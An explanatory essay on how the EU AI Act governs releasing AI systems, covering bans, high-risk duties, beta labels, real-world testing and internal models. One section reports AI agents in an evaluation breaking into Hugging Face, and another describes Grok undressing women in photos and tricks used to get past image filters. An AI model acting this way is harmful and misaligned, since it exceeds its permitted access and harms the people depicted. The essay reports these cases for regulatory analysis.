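# Prohibiting the release of unfinished or harmful AI systems: what safety obligations before deployment require in practice

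## What does it mean to forbid the release of an AI system?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, sets conditions that a company must meet before it releases certain AI systems, and bans the release of a few others. For example, from 2 December 2027, a company will be able to sell in the EU software that sorts job applicants' CVs only after an assessment has shown that the software meets a list of legal requirements. For this kind of product, the company carries out the assessment itself. By contrast, since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU has been allowed to sell an app made to turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nudes without their consent, or to offer one free as part of a business. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview by the EU's executive body, lists CV-sorting software among the "high-risk" uses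 of AI and these "nudification" apps among nine prohibited practices.

The maker of the CV sorter can release it after doing specified work and keeping the evidence, but the maker of the nudification app cannot release it whatever evidence it provides. Most AI systems face neither restriction, because the Commission regards them as posing little or no risk.

### Models, systems and who answers for them

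An AI model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the product around it that people use. A chatbot and a CV sorter, for example, are separate systems that can run on the same language model. *Recital 97*, in the Act's preamble, gives a user interface as an example of what a developer must add before a model becomes a system. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, have no separate legal definition. In its FAQ, the European Commission treats them as systems that will typically contain a general-purpose model.

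The distinction matters because the Act puts one set of duties on those who release general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) and another on those who release systems. The line between them is hard to draw. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a 2026 survey of existing definitions, finds that terms coined for early machine learning fit large language models poorly. The division also causes practical problems. A firm that sells a CV sorter often did not train the model inside it, so it depends on the model's supplier for part of its evidence. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, the supplier and the seller of a high-risk system must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give, and either can be fined for failing to do so.

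*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the Act's definitions of provider and deployer. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name or trademark, for payment or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The software firm that makes the CV sorter is the provider, the employer that runs it is the deployer, and the job applicant is neither. An employer that commissions a CV sorter from a contractor and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer. A provider that releases a system in the EU has the same duties whether it is based in California or Lyon.

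### Why the duty attaches to the moment of release

Two events count as release under the Act. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system or model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use, or starting to use one's own system for its intended purpose. The Act therefore applies to an employer that builds a CV sorter and never sells it, from the day the employer starts using it.

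The EU AI Act mostly does not apply before a system is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, except for tests in real-world conditions, which have their own rules.

Part of the reason is constitutional. The EU legislated mainly under its power to regulate the internal market, which concerns what people supply on that market. The preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) records that some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules, and that diverging rules could break up the internal market. Under the Act, a system that meets the common conditions can circulate throughout the EU, and member states may not add restrictions unless the Act authorises them.

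Release is also a practical point at which to regulate, because it gives the law a date and a responsible party. In its guidance on product law, the European Commission explains that each individual product enters the EU market only once, and that this date determines which requirements it must meet. Release is also the last moment when the provider alone can correct or abandon the system. Afterwards, deployers come to rely on it, and if the provider has let people download a model, nobody can recall every copy.

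This choice leaves a gap in what the Act covers before release or without it. The rule on a company's own use narrows the gap for systems, but models have no equivalent of putting into service. Recital 97 exempts a model that its maker uses for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a recital only guides interpretation, and this one also has the model duties begin at placing on the market, so how far the Act reaches a powerful model that its maker keeps in-house is open to argument.

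### Five ways to keep a bad system from the public

To protect people from bad AI systems, a legislature can ban a system's release outright, ban it unless the provider meets conditions, require a licence from the state, require the publication of safety information, or impose liability after harm. Real laws mix these approaches, which differ most in who has to prove what, and therefore in what happens to a system when nobody is sure whether it is safe.

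With an outright ban, the legislature has decided in advance that a system may not be released. The provider doesn't have to prove anything. An authority that wants to stop or fine the provider must show that the system falls within the wording of the ban, so doubt on that point favours the provider. That wording can still include conditions. The nudification ban, for example, covers any system whose purpose is to make such images, but it covers an ordinary image generator only if the images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

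A conditional ban forbids release by default and permits it only when set conditions are met. According to recital 46 of the AI Act, high-risk systems should reach the market only if they comply with mandatory requirements. The provider has to demonstrate compliance before release by completing a conformity assessment and compiling technical documentation. A provider who believes that its system is not high-risk, even though its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, must document why before releasing it. However, no official has to approve the release. A system of doubtful safety should stay off the market until its residual risk, the risk left after protective measures, is acceptable, but in many cases the provider makes that judgement. An authority that disagrees after release has to make its own finding of non-compliance.

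Under a licensing system, the state decides whether a product can be released, instead of the provider. The provider must keep the product off the market until it persuades the state to approve it. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), an advocacy group's proposals to the US Congress, recommended this for the most advanced general-purpose systems. A model would need an independent audit and a licence if it crossed any of several thresholds, such as 10^25 computing operations in training, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or a set score on a benchmark. The developer would have to prove the system's safety, security and net public benefit. The institute argues that nobody should rely on profit-seeking companies to verify their own highest-risk products.

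That argument has force, but the same document acknowledges that the ability to assess a system's risks in advance is limited and that there is no established benchmark for hazardous behaviour. If developers have no accepted way to prove safety, a licensing authority would have to either refuse nearly every system or approve systems without proof that they are safe. Conditional bans have the same weakness, but it is less visible because the provider approves its own system.

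The AI Act contains something close to a licence, but it covers the use of a system rather than its release. Where police are allowed to use live facial recognition in public places, a court or independent authority must normally authorise each use beforehand. It can do so only if it is satisfied, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate.

A duty to publish safety information lets the company decide whether to release its AI system. The company might have to publish its test results, for example, or its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, and a regulator could punish it for publishing nothing or publishing something false. The regulator has to prove the violation, and the rule doesn't require anyone to show that the system is safe. The company could publish an alarming test result and release the system the same day without breaking the rule. Any pressure to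 delay or cancel the release comes from the customers, investors and journalists who read what the company publishes.

Liability leaves even more to the company, at least at first. The company can release what it likes, and anyone the system injures can sue. Ordinarily the claimant has to prove the damage, the defect or carelessness, and the causal link between them. With AI, that may mean explaining software the claimant has never been able to inspect. A legislature can shift this burden. The Future of Life Institute proposed strict liability for the most advanced systems, so that the developer pays however careful it was. For a tier below, it proposed a presumption of negligence that the developer would have to rebut. The prospect of a large judgment may deter a reckless release, but a claimant who cannot prove the case bears the loss. The AI Act leaves existing rights to compensation in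 place.

The EU chose the conditional ban for high-risk AI systems and modelled it on its own product-safety law. The AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, a group of EU laws from 2008 and 2019 on how companies market products and how authorities police them. The legislature sets general requirements, standards bodies write the technical detail, and the manufacturer shows compliance and attaches the CE marking before the product goes on sale. National authorities then monitor products on the market. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022*, the Commission's handbook to these laws, covered software before the AI Act existed. The law firm Cooley (2022) noted a new passage suggesting that manufacturers must foresee the risks of a product's software when they place the product on the market.

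Product safety regulation is an imperfect fit for AI systems. A provider of a high-risk AI system has to manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and it is harder to measure whether a CV sorter treats applicants fairly than whether a kettle overheats.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates, which take in the 2026 amendment:

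| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these rules, the bans, the literacy duties and the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
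| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The amendment postponed the last two dates. It delayed the duties for the listed uses, originally due on 2 August 2026, by sixteen months, and those for regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027, by twelve months. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

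In the amendment's preamble, the legislature gave two main reasons, delays with standards and with national authorities, and argued that together they would raise compliance costs too much to justify keeping the original date. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to produce technical standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

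A provider can comply without following a standard, but it then gets no presumption of compliance and must work out for itself what terms such as "sufficiently representative" data mean. For the listed uses, the legislature's case therefore rests more on cost and uncertainty than on impossibility. The case is stronger for some regulated products, whose manufacturers may skip an outside assessment only if they have applied standards or equivalent EU specifications covering all the AI requirements. The new deadlines are fixed dates that apply even if the remaining standards are not ready.

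Not all the national authorities are in place yet, although member states had until August 2025 to designate them. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that in late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the new ban. Belgium's draft law was still waiting for a parliamentary vote, with no date set. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly, but a ban can evidently bind companies in a country before anyone there has the power to enforce it.

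In early December 2026, both the old and new bans apply, along with the duties for general-purpose models, the transparency rules and the literacy duties. The requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply to anyone. A company can put a CV sorter on the EU market this month without the assessment described at the start, and can generally keep selling that version after December 2027 if it does not significantly change the design. It must still obey data protection, employment and anti-discrimination law.

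## When does the law treat an AI system as unfinished?

The AI Act has no category of unfinished system, and none of its definitions, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, describes one. Compliance depends on whether a company has released the system and, if so, whether the system meets the requirements for its kind. A CV sorter that crashes every hour breaks no rule of the Act while it stays in its maker's laboratory. If the maker sells it to an employer in 2028, it will probably break several, and the promise of a better version won't excuse that.

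### What a "beta" label changes

Software companies often label early public versions "beta", "preview" or "experimental" to warn users to expect faults. Whatever the label, a system is legally placed on the market when it is first supplied commercially, paid or free, even if it is incomplete. A free public beta of a CV sorter therefore counts as placed on the market if the company offers it as part of its business.

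A company that wanted to dispute this could cite the Commission's guidance on product law. In the Commission's view, a product can reach the market only once its manufacture is complete, and handing over pre-production units for testing is not a release. A provider running a short trial with a few testers under contract could plausibly call its beta a pre-production unit. The argument weakens as the trial grows. If five hundred employers rank real applicants with the beta, they are using the product, even if they are also testing it. Software also has no obvious point at which manufacture ends, since its makers keep changing it for years.

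The Act's wording supports this reading. Under Article 3(57), temporary testing outside a laboratory does not count as release, provided that it meets all the conditions of one of the testing schemes described below. That requirement would be pointless if calling something a test were enough. So a provider that runs an open beta of a high-risk system without meeting the conditions has probably released it.

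Labelling a system "experimental" can still matter indirectly, because whether a system is high-risk often depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional materials and statements. A chatbot whose maker consistently describes it as an experiment, unsuitable for hiring decisions, may have a different intended purpose from one sold to recruiters. But because advertising counts too, a provider that promotes its system for ranking job candidates gains little by calling it "experimental" in the small print.

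A company that calls its system a "research preview" may be relying on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. That exemption is hard to apply to a preview offered to customers, because the company is supplying them with a product even if it also learns from how they use it.

### The exception for unfinished software in the Cyber Resilience Act

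Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, does mention unfinished software. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include software and connected devices. Article 4(3) stops member states from blocking unfinished software that fails those requirements, provided the manufacturer meets two conditions. The manufacturer must supply the software only for as long as testing requires, and must attach a visible sign saying that it does not comply and will be available only for testing.

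The preamble gives alpha versions, beta versions and release candidates as examples. It also calls for manufacturers to assess the risks before they release a test version, meet the security requirements as far as possible, and never force users to upgrade to it. The exception does not extend to safety components under other EU product laws. The Act sets no maximum number of days, but it limits the release to the time testing requires, which should rule out keeping a product in beta for years after that testing is done.

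Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for listed uses such as hiring. From then on, a company could put the required sign on a test version of its CV sorter and satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, yet still break the AI Act, because the exception for unfinished software covers only software that fails to comply "with this Regulation", meaning the Cyber Resilience Act. The legislature did link the two laws on cybersecurity, so a high-risk AI system that demonstrably meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. It made no such link for unfinished software, which makes it hard to argue that the exception carries over to the AI Act.

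### Lawful ways to test an incomplete system

Much testing needs no permission under the AI Act. The Article 2(8) exemption lets a provider run its CV sorter on invented applications, or on old ones if data protection law allows, but not on people who are applying for jobs now. To run that kind of real-world trial on a high-risk system before completing the full assessment, a provider has to use one of the Act's schemes.

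A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time. The provider and the authority agree a written plan, which can include trials in real conditions. The authority gives guidance and can suspend the testing if nobody can reduce a significant risk. Authorities cannot fine a provider under the AI Act if it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, but the provider remains liable for damage to third parties. At the end, the authority writes a report, which regulators and notified bodies (the independent organisations that assess some systems) must take "positively into account". The report may speed up the conformity assessment, but it doesn't replace it.

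Sandboxes may open too late for many of the first providers who need them. Each member state must have one running, either its own or one shared with other states, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required. Authorities then have up to three months to answer an application. If a country used all the time allowed, a company that applied on the opening day might not enter the sandbox until early November 2027, a month before the duties for listed uses begin.

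Article 60 allows a provider to test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox. It covers the listed uses and some regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products, in the country where the test would take place. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, except where national law does not recognise approval by silence. An overstretched authority could therefore let a test go ahead without examining it, although it can still make unannounced inspections during the test.

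The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why. Participants must give informed consent beforehand and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test until it can.

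These conditions are hard to meet for a CV sorter. An applicant who badly wants the job may not feel free to refuse the test, so the employer would need to show that it treats those who refuse the same as everyone else. The employer can easily disregard a ranking while the job is open, but not once it has hired someone else. The safest test would probably run alongside an ordinary human selection and have no influence on it. That would protect the applicants, but the provider would learn less about how recruiters behave when they rely on the system.

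The law makes an exception for law enforcement systems. A provider can test one without people's consent if asking for it would prevent the test, as long as the test and its outcome don't negatively affect those people and the provider deletes their data afterwards.

The 2026 amendment added Article 60a for products covered by a separate group of EU laws, including those on cars and aircraft. Member states may choose whether to allow real-world tests of AI in these products. If they do, the provider and the authority must agree a plan, and most of Article 60's conditions apply, including those on duration, consent and oversight. The condition that someone can reverse or disregard the system's decisions does not apply, probably because a car's decision to swerve can't be undone after a collision. The consent condition may not cover everyone a test affects, because the Act defines the subject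 of a test as a person who participates in it. That clearly includes a passenger in an experimental car, but perhaps not a pedestrian who crosses the road in front of it.

### Whether the system works

People also call a system unfinished when it does not do what its maker claims. Article 15 of the AI Act addresses this by requiring high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lives, but it gives no figure. In its request for technical standards, the Commission described accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which its maker designed it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that "accuracy" here does not mean the statistic of that name, which is the share of all answers that are correct.

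The difference is large when a system looks for something rare. The paper's example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma. A program that always outputs "no melanoma" is wrong 20 times, so it is 99.8% accurate but finds none of them. A program that finds 19 of the 20 but raises false alarms for 500 healthy people is wrong 501 times. Only this second program could help a patient, even though its accuracy is lower, at about 95%.

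Someone therefore has to choose what to measure, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues count as the first of four choices the Act leaves open. The developer must then balance one measure against another, in this example by deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer. It must also choose the test data. Results from patients whom a doctor has already referred to a skin clinic may be a poor guide to how the system would perform on the general public, among whom the disease is much rarer. Finally, the developer has to set a pass mark. Statistics alone can't settle these choices, because each involves a judgement about which errors matter and who should bear them.

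The Act requires the provider's technical documentation to list the performance measures used, justify them, and state the expected accuracy both overall and for particular groups of people. European standards bodies are also writing a standard on accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select and validate measures but not to set a passing score, because acceptable error rates differ so much between uses and experts do not agree on them. A regulator who disagrees with the provider's pass mark therefore has to challenge a documented judgement without an official threshold to cite.

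Most AI systems don't face even this weak requirement, because Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. A general chatbot that answers half its questions wrongly does not breach it, though consumer protection law may apply if the company advertised better performance. By contrast, a high-risk system is unlawful to release if its provider has skipped the assessment, however well the system works.

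### Systems that never leave the company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The system was unfinished in any ordinary sense, and no condition on release would have prevented the break-in.

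METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had warned of this kind of danger in 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. A powerful model can endanger people outside the company before it is released. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR considers testing before release probably necessary, but insufficient. Internal use can also last for months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did.

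Pistillo calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers such use. For AI systems, the best argument that it does rests on the definition of "putting into service", which includes a provider's own use of a system in the EU for its intended purpose. A coding agent that a company's engineers in Paris rely on every day fits that definition well. The Hugging Face agents are a weaker case, because OpenAI was evaluating them and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial meant to gather data on a system used for its intended purpose. That definition describes a planned experiment better than an evaluation in which agents break into another company's servers, though one could argue that such an evaluation also counts.

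Even if this argument succeeded, it would achieve little, because the demanding requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and AI research is not among the listed uses. The duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk would matter most for a powerful internal model, but as TNW observes, they apply once a provider places the model on the market.

The European Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly. According to its *General FAQ* on the guidelines for general-purpose models, the phrase can cover internal use that is essential to a product or service for others or that affects people's rights, because recital 97 does not exempt such use. On this reading, a company could not avoid the duties by keeping a model private while using it to run a public service. Product law more generally gives some support for a broad reading. Cooley noted that an example in the Commission's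 2022 product guidance seemed to treat supply to a company's own employees as placing on the market, though this appears to conflict with the same guidance's rule on products made for own use.

The Act is harder to apply to a model used purely for research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. By definition, a model's provider must also have placed it on the market, so strictly speaking, an unreleased model has no provider to carry the duties. The Commission's guidelines cannot change that wording. According to the FAQ, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

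The Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they meet the model duties, has been read as support for the view that those duties also cover models that are never released. The underlying duty is to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Pistillo reads the Code as hinting at internal use for AI research, and notes that it lists the capability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk. These passages show that a provider's risk assessment should look beyond what customers do with a model, but not that a provider must assess a model that has no customers. The more natural reading is that a company that releases a model must account for risks from its development and from the company's own use of it, while a model that the company never releases may fall outside the duty.

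At least one duty starts earlier, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. The FAQ describes this duty too as one for models headed for the EU market. The AI Office was supposed to explain how the other duties apply during development, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the guidelines, found no significant explanation in the final text.

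METR's proposals would close more of this gap than a wider definition of release would. METR recommends that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and secure a model against theft before they develop a more powerful one. Earlier testing alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. The more relevant proposals are for companies to monitor their models internally and disclose how they manage the risks of developing them. A legislature could apply such duties when internal use begins, or when a model has certain capabilities, without regulating ordinary research. California's Senate Bill 53, which Pistillo cites, already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

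## Which AI systems count as too harmful to release?

Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes how the AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk and sets conditions for high-risk ones. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and minimal-risk systems are subject to almost none.

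A system's risk level depends mostly on what it is for and where people use it, and less on its technology, so the same software can be illegal in an office and legal in a shop. General-purpose models have a separate classification based on their capabilities.

### The practices that Article 5 bans

Article 5 of the Act originally contained eight bans, on AI systems for:

- manipulating or deceiving people into decisions that cause significant harm
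- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality in a way that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
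- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- deducing someone's race, religion, political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation from biometric data
- identifying people live in public places for the police, for example by facial recognition, outside a few exceptions.

The police ban covers only use, so a company may still sell such a system as a high-risk one. The other seven bans also cover release.

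The Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban on inferring emotions to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. The ban therefore covers software that watches video interviews and scores how enthusiastic or nervous each job applicant seems, but not a program that judges the tone of a cover letter. Noting that an applicant smiled doesn't count as inferring an emotion, but concluding from the smile that she is happy does.

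The ban applies only in workplaces and education, but under the guidelines recruitment counts as part of the workplace. The exception for medical and safety reasons does not cover general stress monitoring, even if the company argues that spotting stressed applicants protects their health. The company therefore cannot release the software for interviews, however accurate it is. According to the Act's preamble, it is doubtful that such software can be reliable at all, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers.

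If the company sold the same software to shops that wanted to gauge customers' reactions, the ban would not apply. Emotion recognition is listed as a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the company would need to complete an assessment first. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, therefore calls for a case-by-case assessment under Article 5. It also describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding, so a provider that follows all of them could still lose in court. The guidelines are detailed, running to well over 100 pages according to Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law firm's summary.

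### How the Grok scandal led to two new bans

Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the network, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of the pictures showed children.

Regulators responded with the powers they already had. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, investigated X under the Online Safety Act, and California's attorney general investigated xAI. In January, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. X announced changes to reduce the spread of such images, but these did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), which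 cited reporting by Politico.

The DSA gave the Commission a way to act against X, but not against most makers of nudification apps. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the law binds online platforms and search engines. It could therefore apply to Grok as a feature of X, but may not cover a standalone app that undresses people in photographs. Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the amendment, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes.

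The Commission had already proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and delay parts of it. That proposal did not change the list of banned practices, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Members of the Parliament called for a ban on nudification tools in January 2026, and several governments also proposed additions to the list. The Parliament and the member states had a provisional deal by 8 May, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban became law in July with the rest of the amendment.

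### When missing safeguards make a release illegal

The amendment added two bans, which the Commission counts as one. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. It applies regardless of consent and includes wholly synthetic material that depicts no real child.

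On their own, those definitions would cover almost any capable image generator, so Article 5(1a) limits the ban on release to two cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendment, sets them out.

The first case is a system intended to make the forbidden material. The second is a system that both lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and can produce the material without significant technical modification, as "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design, training, capabilities or user-facing features. "Reproducible" is undefined, but it most naturally means that users can obtain such images repeatedly, so one freak result isn't enough.

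Under the second case, an image generator that blocks requests to undress real people is legal, while one with identical abilities that doesn't block them is banned, even if its maker never wanted anyone to use it that way. Because the missing safeguard is part of the offence, the rule is in practice a safety requirement for any system that can readily produce such material. It took effect a year before the requirements for high-risk systems. Unlike those requirements, it doesn't make the provider of an ordinary image generator complete a conformity assessment or submit test results, so an authority may learn of a missing safeguard only after someone has abused the system.

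The preamble to the European Union's amendment lists possible safeguards, including removing explicit material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and letting people report images. These measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is looser than the article's, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. A court would probably use the preamble to reject a demand for perfection, since no filter stops every attempt. But no one has yet settled how many failures are too many, and a filter that is good enough today may fall behind the state of the art next year.

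Under this test, a general image generator that people use through a website has an innocent purpose, but its maker can foresee that some users will upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for a nude version. The maker therefore needs safeguards that withstand foreseeable tricks, such as describing the request as a medical drawing. A new trick alone does not make the release illegal. However, the maker must correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so ignoring a widely shared trick for months would be hard to defend.

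A specialised app sold for undressing people in photographs falls under the intended-purpose test. A content filter can't exempt it from the ban, but consent can in principle. An adult performer may use an app to make explicit pictures of herself, and a company may sell one for that purpose. According to the preamble, such an app should have a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A box the user ticks to confirm that "everyone has agreed" would probably fall short, because it doesn't show that the person in the picture agreed. The ban doesn't cover clothes try-on apps that expose no intimate parts.

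Open-source systems are the hardest to judge. The Act exempts many of them from its rules, but not from Article 5. Once people have downloaded a system, its provider can't monitor their requests or repair their copies, and they may be able to remove its filters. Much then depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Retraining the model on thousands of explicit pictures probably counts, while deleting one line of code that switches on a filter probably doesn't. The amendment is unclear about cases in between, such as installing a small add-on file that someone else has trained, which anyone can do in minutes. According to the preamble, the way a provider distributes a system affects what corrections are reasonable. For a downloadable system, this makes the precautions taken before release more important, especially the choice of training data. A developer that publishes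 a model with no interface could also argue that the ban doesn't apply, because it covers AI systems and not models.

The new bans would have covered only part of what Grok did. Users obtained the images with simple requests, so the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible, and the safeguards clearly failed. But many users asked for women in bikinis or underwear, and the preamble excludes from the ban partially nude images that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. A provider that blocked nudity but let users put any woman into a bikini could therefore comply, although other laws on privacy and personal data may still protect her.

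That narrow scope was partly deliberate. In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April policy brief for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but asked lawmakers to protect legitimate uses. The final text lets providers develop the technical ability to make such images, and it prohibits deployers from using a system only if their purpose is to produce the forbidden material. A magazine that retouches landscapes with a badly protected generator therefore commits no offence, though the generator's provider may have committed one.

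A defence for activities that national law permits also lets providers test whether their systems can make child abuse material. Without it, a company might have to break the law to test its filter.

The Act does not cover a teenager who uses an AI tool at home to undress a classmate in a picture, because its definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, though criminal law may. The ban works mainly by cutting off the supply of tools, which is difficult when their makers are anonymous or abroad. That may explain why the Commission has turned to the companies that carry the apps. Stanciuc reported in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) that it was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users. Providers have to apply the new tests without final guidance. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according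 to Techkoll's Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Uses and products that are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or the product that contains it. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It covers only particular uses within each area. In education, for example, it includes software that marks exams but not software that predicts how many lunches a school will need. It also includes systems that judge whether a person can repay a loan but excludes those that detect financial fraud, although a false accusation of fraud can also cause someone to lose access to a bank.

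Article 6(1) covers products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety do not qualify.

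In a lift, for example, AI that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but AI that decides where an empty lift should wait is not, because a mistake would only delay people by a few seconds. An AI controller for a gas boiler is a safety component if a fault could fill a house with carbon monoxide, even if its maker sells it purely as a way to save fuel. The rule on dangerous failures therefore makes it harder for a provider to avoid the classification by leaving safety out of a system's stated purpose.

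The amendment also excluded products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. It moved machinery, including factory robots, out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Can providers classify themselves out of the rules?

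Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four limited jobs. These jobs are performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, and preparing material for an assessment. The preamble's examples include software that detects duplicate applications and software that improves the wording of a finished document.

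The provider decides how its own system is classified. Critics can reasonably object that the provider also has the most to gain from a low classification. Many decisions also depend on preparatory work that seems minor. For example, if software summarises 400 applications for a recruiter who reads only the summaries, an applicant can miss out on the job because of a bad summary.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exception doesn't apply to it. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. A CV sorter that ranks applicants profiles them, so its provider can't use the exception even by describing the ranking as "preparatory". The provider of a tool that only copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table probably can use it.

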